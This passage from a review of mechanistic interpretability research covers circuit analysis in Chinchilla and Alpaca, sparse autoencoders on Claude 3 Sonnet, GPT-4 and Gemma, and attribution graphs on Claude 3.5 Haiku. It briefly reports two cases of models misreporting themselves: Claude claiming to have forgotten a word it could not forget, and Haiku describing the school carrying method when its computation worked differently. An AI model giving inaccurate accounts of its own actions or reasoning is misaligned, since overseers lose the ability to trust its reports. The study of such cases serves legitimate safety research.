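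The study did not cover how Chinchilla works out which answer is correct, although that is the part of MMLU that tests knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues gave only a preliminary account of the content gatherers, and did not trace how the model condenses an option's text into its last token or how a content gatherer selects the correct option. They treated each MLP as a single unit and did not test what the heads do on ordinary text. The study therefore extended the record to 70 billion parameters by partially explaining the last stage of one behavior.

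### A complete algorithm in Alpaca

Two months earlier, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, had taken the opposite approach with a smaller model, Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They wrote down complete algorithms and tested whether the model follows any of them, instead of finding important components and then working out what they do. They told Alpaca to answer "yes" only if a price fell between two amounts, which it did correctly 85 percent of the time.

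All four candidate algorithms solve the task perfectly and differ only in their intermediate steps. One checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. If the range is $2 to $6 and the price is $8, the second check fails and the answer is no. If another prompt has a range of $3 to $7 and a price of $5, both checks succeed. Replacing the first prompt's upper-bound result with the second's changes the algorithm's answer to the first prompt to yes. Wu and colleagues made the corresponding replacement inside Alpaca and counted how often the model's answer matched the algorithm's.

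The result of a check may be spread over many neurons, so they had to search for it. Their method, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, trains a rotation of the model's 4,096-dimensional activation vector so that a block of the rotated coordinates behaves like the variable in the algorithm. It also learns the block's size. The table gives the best agreement across the layers and token positions they searched, and the approximate agreement from a random rotation.

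| Candidate algorithm | Internal variable tested | Best agreement | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound, then decide | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check both bounds | One yes-or-no value for each bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Compare the price with the middle of the range | The midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Pass on the range as a single value | The range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

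The first two algorithms match about as well as a model with 85 percent accuracy allows. They are compatible, because a model that checks both bounds also checks the lower one.

The variables also worked on new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained the rotation for the lower-bound algorithm on one price range, tested it on another, and found no drop in agreement. For the version with both checks, agreement fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

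The transfer tests were necessary because a search with millions of adjustable numbers can find structure by accident. On a LLaMA network with random parameters, which cannot do the task, the method still reached up to 69 percent agreement, about what one gets by always giving the most common answer. Agreement fell to zero in every transfer test. Wu and colleagues expect accidental matches to be more common in very large models, so a good score on the original prompts may be weaker evidence in a larger model.

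Lieberum and colleagues described the same tradeoff. Their decomposition finds the main directions of variation without a specified target, so it is less likely than a trained search to overfit to a hypothesis but more likely to miss a direction that matters. Trained searches have since become more powerful. Mueller and colleagues found that Distributed Alignment Search, the method Wu and colleagues had extended, located such variables best among the methods they compared. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial further improvements from methods with nonlinear parts.

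Alpaca has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters but about 60 times as many as GPT-2 small, and Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied causal methods of this kind to a large general-purpose language model. If the record requires interventions on the model itself, Alpaca may therefore have held it for the two months before the Chinchilla study appeared. The account of Alpaca's algorithm also generalized better to changed prompts than the "Nth item" account did in Chinchilla. But it is less detailed, because Wu and colleagues did not identify the heads or MLPs that compare the price with the bounds. They could also test only algorithms they had thought of.

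### Two readings of Chinchilla

The Chinchilla team concluded that existing techniques worked on a model of this size, but the features it found were messy and some of the results seemed contradictory. Nanda, a co-author but not a main contributor, wrote in a post about the paper that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale", although the engineering was very troublesome. He guessed that features are messy at every size, so researchers could study the messiness in small models, where experiments are much faster. The project was the largest circuit analysis to date, and it left him slightly more optimistic about work on small models.

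A reply under the post suggested that the features might be messy because "second item", "labeled B" and "comes after one wrong answer" all help the model predict the next token, so it need not rely on a single clean solution. In ordinary training data the second option is nearly always B, so nothing forces the model to separate position from label. On this view, the partial failure with random letters comes from what the model learned and would not disappear with better tools.

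Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, and Laura Hiscott count the study as evidence against mechanistic interpretability in their May 2025 AI Frontiers article. They argue that it took months of intensive work, which raises doubts about whether anyone can understand large models this way. They also note that the components Lieberum and colleagues identified performed worse when the task format changed slightly, and conclude that other parts of the model must be involved. They see the study as part of a pattern of promising results that did not hold up, and argue that researchers should study large models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracing every molecule.

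The first point is fair. Nanda described the project as a "many month manual slog", and Lieberum and colleagues called for automation. The amount of labor matters more because the work explained only one stage of one behavior.

The second point is partly right. Changing the separators or removing the introduction made no significant difference, and switching to numbers made the whole model fail, not only the 45 components. The results with random letters are the best evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott, but even there the explanation recovered part of the effect, so it has some value despite its limits. The attempt to write a program for the heads gives some support to another of their arguments, that explanations short enough to understand leave out the edge cases that often matter most for safety. Lieberum and colleagues had found this difficulty with unusual labels.

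### The same task in open models

Chinchilla is a closed model, so outside researchers could not repeat the analysis on it and have studied multiple-choice answering in open models, mostly much smaller ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues examined Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on two standard benchmarks and a simple task about colors. In all three models, a few middle layers determined the choice of letter at the final position, mainly through attention. A single head in layer 24 of Olmo was responsible for most of that layer's effect. Unlike in Chinchilla, the MLPs in Olmo mostly raised the scores of all four letters together.

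When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to Q, Z, R and X only in later layers. Nobody has tested whether Chinchilla does something similar. If it does, its correct letter heads would be only part of the mechanism for random letters, which would fit the partial result with such labels.

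Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) argue in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that earlier studies may have missed much of the process because they concentrated on the final position. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, they could decode the winning option's position right after the model had processed the last option, before it reached the word "Answer", but they could decode the letter only near the end. When they shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the early signal still indicated the winning position and no longer the letter. Patching this signal had almost no effect on the answer, so they showed that the information is present but not that the model uses it in that form. Llama's representations of the labels mainly followed the order of the options, while Qwen's also depended on the alphabet. The mixture of list position and letter identity in Chinchilla may therefore vary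 between models.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found the tetrahedron again in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, a study of why models give up a correct answer after reading a persuasive but false passage. In four families of open models, they traced most of the effect to a few middle-layer heads that copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama-3, the main head's outputs cluster at four corners, one for each option, and successful persuasion moves the output from the correct option's corner to the wrong option's. Sun and colleagues distinguish these heads from Chinchilla's correct letter heads. But they traced the input to such heads further back than the Chinchilla study did, to earlier heads that respond to persuasive keywords, and tested the links by intervention.

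Other results suggest that parts of the mechanism lie well outside the middle layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head from the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B cut its MMLU score from 60.4 to 23.7 percent, slightly below chance, while its scores on math and coding tests fell by about one point. A search like the one in Chinchilla, which starts at the output and selects components by direct effect, could easily miss such a head.

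## 2024: sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma

The GPT-2 small and Chinchilla studies worked with attention heads and whole MLPs. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input, hindered a finer description. For example, one neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

In 2024, teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried to list the concepts that a model represents, instead of choosing a behavior and searching for the components behind it. They mostly did not yet study how the model uses those concepts.

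### More concepts than dimensions

The approach rests on the superposition hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues had proposed for image models. In its current form, the hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, with each feature assigned its own direction. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but when n is in the thousands, it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

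For example, suppose a model uses a vector of two numbers to represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart: France as (1, 0), music as (−0.5, 0.87) and arithmetic as (−0.5, −0.87). A text about France, at strength 2, produces the vector (2, 0). Its dot product with each direction is 2 for France and −1 for the other two, and setting negative values to zero leaves only France. But a text about both France and music, each at strength 2, produces (1, 1.73), and the dot products for those two concepts are then 1 and 1, half the correct values. The scheme therefore works well only if few concepts are active at once. This is plausible for language, since any given text covers very few of the possible topics.

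Superposition is still a hypothesis, and work on open-weight models in 2026 has challenged it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If the hypothesis is right, a researcher who records a model's activations sees only the mixtures and has to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths,

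f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from these strengths,

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i.

Each d_i is the direction of one feature, and the whole set of directions is called a dictionary. Training adjusts w, d and the two sets of constants b to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, so the SAE learns to use few of them for any one input. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to name the features afterward.

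In the example with three directions, take the vector (2, 0.4) and let λ be 0.5. Describing it as France at strength 2 leaves a squared error of 0.16 and adds a penalty of 1, for a loss of 1.16. France at 2.23 plus music at 0.46 reproduces the vector exactly, but the penalty alone brings the loss to 1.35. Training therefore leads to the simpler description, despite its small error. It also leads to strengths that are too low, since reducing France from 2 to 1.75 lowers the loss further, to 1.10. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage.

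The method first attracted wide interest in October 2023, when a team at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper on a one-layer transformer. The team decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some that responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human rater scored the features as far more interpretable than the neurons. The model was even smaller than GPT-2 small, and many doubted that the method would work on a large one.

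### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's team answered this doubt in May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, using the exact version that customers were using at the time. They worked on the residual stream at one point, halfway through the model. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP's hidden layer, which makes training cheaper, and they expected the middle of the model to contain the most abstract concepts. They trained three dictionaries:

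| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A feature was counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

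Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. One feature responded to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another responded to functions that add two numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues also found features for particular positions in a list, whatever the items were. These are close to the "Nth item" representation that the Chinchilla team suspected its correct letter heads used.

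Templeton and colleagues used a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to check their labels for four features. It rated how well each label matched about 1,000 passages on which the feature was active. The match was very good where a feature was strongly active and got worse as activity weakened. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They had picked these four features because their meanings were easy to state. In a fairer comparison, automated scoring rated 100 random features as significantly more interpretable on average than 100 random neurons.

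These tests measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble testing whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, and had no rigorous measure of it. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature was strongly active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. The second property matters at least as much as the first if a safety team wants to detect deception by watching a feature.

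### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge

In the best-known experiment, Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature on. At every token, they split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. They set the bridge feature in the reconstruction to ten times its highest recorded value, left the error unchanged, and ran the later layers on the altered vector. When asked about itself, Claude then claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version with this change for 24 hours, which drew wide press attention. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) reported in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that this version brought up the bridge whatever the question.

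Other features also had effects that fit their labels. When the researchers forced the code error feature up, Claude invented an error message for correct code. When they forced it far below zero, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. These results are better evidence than labels alone, because the researchers chose each label by looking at texts where the feature was active, then tested the label on texts where the feature was inactive.

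These interventions are weaker evidence about the feature's normal role. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond any value they had seen in ordinary text to get an interesting effect, and at extreme values, such as a hundred times that maximum, the model typically produced nonsense. They suspected that a feature normally acts together with related ones, so a single feature needs an exaggerated value to have a visible effect. Interventions this large do not show how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer about San Francisco.

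### How much of the model the dictionary misses

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. In general, a concept's chance of having its own feature depended on how often it came up in the training text. Templeton and colleagues found a simple rule of thumb: a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion features in use. The largest one had 12 million. (A missing feature doesn't mean that the information is missing, since a model could represent New York City by combining "large city that is not a capital" with "in New York State".)

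Anthropic's researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a complete set of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with their current methods would take much more compute than training the model had. This is a new form of the old worry that interpretability does not scale. Researchers can now extract some features from a model of almost any size, but the compute needed to extract nearly all of them becomes prohibitive.

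### GPT-4 and the price of an imperfect reconstruction

Two weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) reported an SAE for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. They also studied the residual stream at a single layer, in their case five-sixths of the way through the model.

OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 keeps only the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so the loss no longer needs the penalty on their strength that causes shrinkage. OpenAI also changed how training starts and added a second loss term to train dead features. Only 7 percent of the features in its largest dictionary were dead, compared with 65 percent in Anthropic's largest.

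Because they trained many SAEs of different sizes, Gao and colleagues could fit a formula for the reconstruction error. For a dictionary of n features with k active at once, they found

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k),

where an error of 1 is what one gets by always guessing the average activation. With k at 32, making the dictionary ten times larger reduces the first part by about 31 percent. The second part does not depend on n and stays at about 0.20. If the formula holds for much larger dictionaries, a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained no matter how many features one adds. Gao and colleagues suggested that some of this remainder could be noise, or structure of a kind that a sum of a few directions does not capture.

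"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. At a fixed k, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A dictionary of a given size therefore describes a larger model less completely.

In the most informative test, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. Every other layer was intact, but losing the part of the activations that the SAE missed raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

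The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the whole residual stream to zero, a change that ruins the model. As an invented example, suppose the loss is 2.00 normally, 12.00 with the stream at zero and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction then recovers 98.2 percent of the gap, but the remaining 0.18 could still be the difference between a leading model and a much weaker one. For this reason, Gao and colleagues considered the comparison with training compute more natural.

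They also cautioned that many of the passages on which a feature was active, particularly in GPT-4, did not adequately fit a single meaning. Labels can hide this problem. In an example they took from earlier work, a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high automated score because it covered every case in which the feature was active, although it also covered many in which the feature was inactive.

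### Gemma: smaller models, every layer

The dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4 each covered one layer of a closed model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) published SAEs for open models in the Gemma 2 family. These covered the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but only the residual stream in 3 of the 46 layers of the largest model, which has 27 billion.

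The main release contained more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 if you count versions of the same SAE with different numbers of active features. Together they had more than 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to cover every layer because tracing a circuit requires features at every step from input to output.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that training the SAEs took over 20 percent of the compute used for GPT-3 and about 15 percent of the compute used for Gemma 2 9B, excluding part of the latter's training compute. Storage was also an obstacle, because SAEs learn from activation vectors, which take up far more space than the text that produced them. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one location in the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, because running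 the model again for each new SAE would have taken far more resources.

The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), was released in December 2025 and extended full coverage to models of up to 27 billion parameters. It provides SAEs for every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, the smallest of which has 270 million parameters. It also includes transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP's computation instead of describing its activations at one point, and some tools that span several layers. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. That is more than 20 times the combined parameter count of the five models.

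This work on Gemma doesn't count as progress when measured by model size, because Gemma's 27 billion parameters are well short of Chinchilla's 70 billion. But features at every layer of a medium-sized open model may help explain behavior more than features at one layer of a much larger closed model, and outside researchers can check findings about an open model.

### A partial explanation of one answer

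A dictionary identifies concepts at some location in a model, but it doesn't describe how the model computes them from the prompt or turns them into an answer. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet did lead to a few small steps toward explaining behavior.

In one experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The correct answer is Sacramento, and the model's most likely alternative was Albany. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much less likely Sacramento became relative to Albany. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activity and the California feature 97th, so a researcher reading down the list of most active features would probably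 have missed both.

The effects also changed sensibly when the sentence was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps, perhaps because those steps took place in other layers. Even in the Bryant example, all five features come from the same layer. The experiment shows that they matter to the answer, but not whether the model went from Bryant to the Lakers, then to Los Angeles and then to California, or retrieved several of these facts at once.

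When they were released, none of the 2024 dictionaries supported an explanation that ran from prompt to output, as the GPT-2 small circuit does. Under the measure's usual definition, which requires an explained behavior, the best new candidate was an explanation of part of one answer to one prompt, and Chinchilla's multiple-choice mechanism was still the more substantial result. If naming concepts in a model were enough, the 2024 record would belong to either Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, but neither model's size is public.

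### Are the features useful?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, objected in May 2024 that the Claude 3 Sonnet paper had not shown that SAEs were useful in practice. He had published predictions about the paper before it came out, and judged that the results fell short of his expectations. He considered interpretable features and striking edits comparatively easy to produce, and would have found it more convincing if SAEs had beaten existing methods at a practical task, such as finding and removing a harmful behavior.

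Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. They compared steering with features to one simpler method, which steers the model using the difference between its activations on one or two examples of a concept and its activations on contrasting examples. In seven cases where steering with a feature had worked, the simpler method worked about as well in two and failed in five. But they had chosen cases where features were known to succeed, and had given the simpler method very few examples. They acknowledged that it might do as well or better with more.

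The better argument in "Scaling Monosemanticity" is that a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. When the researchers told Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a transformer with the word still in its context. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. Setting that feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. A researcher designing a test for dishonesty might not have started with that concept. This is still a single case, and it does not meet Casper's demand for a practical advantage over other methods.

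### Dictionaries for random networks

A more technical objection concerns the scores researchers use to judge SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how well SAEs score on a network that has learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on versions with random parameters. Some of these versions were the model before training, and others had parameters redrawn at random with the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

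A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored each feature by writing a description of it from examples, then using the description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in passages of text. The control scored near chance, but the random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, and their activations were about as easy to reconstruct. A high average score therefore does not show that an SAE has found anything a network learned in training.

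Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network can contain interpretable features because text may already have a sparse structure, with each word or topic appearing only occasionally, and the network preserves much of this structure or even amplifies it. A feature that is active on a single word is easy to describe and score, even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

They found a difference in how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. Two earlier comparisons had also found differences between trained and random networks, one in the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity* and the other in models trained on chess.

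The objection is strongest against claims about a dictionary as a whole. For example, Templeton and colleagues' automated comparison showed that randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons in the same trained model, but it didn't show how features from a randomized Claude would have scored. The objection is much weaker against features with their own causal tests. A random network can't find bugs, so turning down a feature couldn't make it overlook one. A feature tied to a single word also couldn't distinguish a function that calls an adding function from one that calls a multiplying function.

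In the smallest Pythia models, the automated scores were noticeably lower for random networks than for trained ones, but the gap narrowed in the larger models. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show whether the trend continues in a model like GPT-4. If it does, the scores that are practical to compute for millions of features will be least informative in the models where researchers depend on them most.

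## 2025: attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on a method for tracing how a model gets from one concept to the next, which the 2024 dictionaries did not show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it, largely on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the model's answer.

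### A transcoder in place of the MLPs

A transcoder, unlike an SAE, takes the same input as an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output from a small number of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, an earlier paper by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, explains why this helps. An SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP means accounting for all of those neurons. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation with its own features, so a researcher can trace the signal from one feature to the next.

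Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the strengths of that layer's features are

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l)),

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

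ŷ(l) = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec(k→l) a(k).

Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs much shorter. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model should continue with "Denmark". When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model builds up the concept over several layers.

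The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs swapped for the transcoder. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, small errors in each layer add up, and the replacement model alone is too inaccurate to stand in for the original.

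### From the replacement model to a graph

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The replacement model's outputs then exactly match the original model's on that prompt. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute their outputs through the same steps. The error terms appear in the graph as nodes that affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained.

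They also freeze the divisors in the model's rescaling steps and the attention patterns, so each head gives every position the same weight as in the original run. With these fixed, every active feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An earlier feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a fixed weight, which covers every direct route between the two features, through the residual stream or attention heads.

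Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives input from three sources. A "Texas" feature at strength 4 with a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, a "say a capital" feature at strength 3 with a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total input is 3.5, and "Texas" supplies 57 percent of it. If a "Dallas" feature supplies half of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" accounts for about 29 percent of the input to "say Austin".

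A feature may affect the answer by many such paths. If S is the table of all these shares, calculated from the absolute sizes of the contributions, then

S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of every node on every other. The first term covers direct links, the second covers paths with two steps, and so on.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is to prune the graph. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the answer, then the links responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 links. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

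The researchers then label the features and group them by hand. For example, when the 18-layer model completes the acronym of a fictional organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers treat the three as one because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough. The simple diagrams in both papers therefore depend on human judgment about which differences between features matter.

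A graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues test it on the original model. They change a group of features, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not have adjusted the groups to fit the results.

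### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the state's capital, or it could have memorized a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model say the name of a capital. The Texas features and this group both activate features that make the model say "Austin". The graph also has links from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas.

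The interventions supported the main route. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

The best evidence came from swapping features between prompts. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They could also replace Texas with places that are not U.S. states, but some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into a mechanism for states.

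This improves on the Kobe Bryant example in Claude 3 Sonnet, which did not establish the order of the steps. In Haiku, the researchers identified an intermediate step, changed it, and got the answer the proposed algorithm implies. The result still concerns one sentence, and the graph does not show how much of the answer normally comes from the direct route.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In a second case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

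The researchers found that before the model began the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end with "habit" instead. TIME reported that suppressing the rhyme features made it end with "jaguar", which fits the subject but doesn't rhyme. In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and turned on a feature for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

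The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features activated others that introduce comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to one that leads to "habit". When the model rewrote the whole line after an intervention, it wrote a different sentence that led to the new ending. Explaining a mechanism that shapes a whole line goes beyond explaining single tokens.

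To see whether this worked beyond one couplet, they turned on the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" rather than a line ending in "night". The new line doesn't rhyme with the first, so the experiment shows that the feature can determine the ending, but not how the model normally finds a rhyme. One published "rabbit" example ends with "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

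The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's addition is a useful third case because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, instead of guessing its meaning from samples of text. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other finds its last digit with features that act like entries in an addition table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

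When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit and kept the same estimate of the sum's size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicts that the last digit will change and the rough size will not, but it does not reliably predict the new digit.

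The researchers also mislabeled several addition features when they looked only at passages of ordinary text. For example, they took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be one for sums ending in 5. They expected such errors to be much worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, for which no complete table of inputs exists.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said the share was hard to quantify, and they chose the prompts themselves, so the figure does not show that the method explains a quarter of Haiku's behavior. The published cases are all successes, and even in these the researchers believe they found only a small part of what the model does.

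| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's, but nearly twice the error. The 50 percent agreement on the next token comes from the 18-layer model, so we can't assume that Haiku's replacement model does as well.

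The part of the computation missing from an attribution graph can be the part needed to explain the behavior. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what suppressed the "can't answer" features. The researchers found out by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they needed a hypothesis before they knew which prompts to compare.

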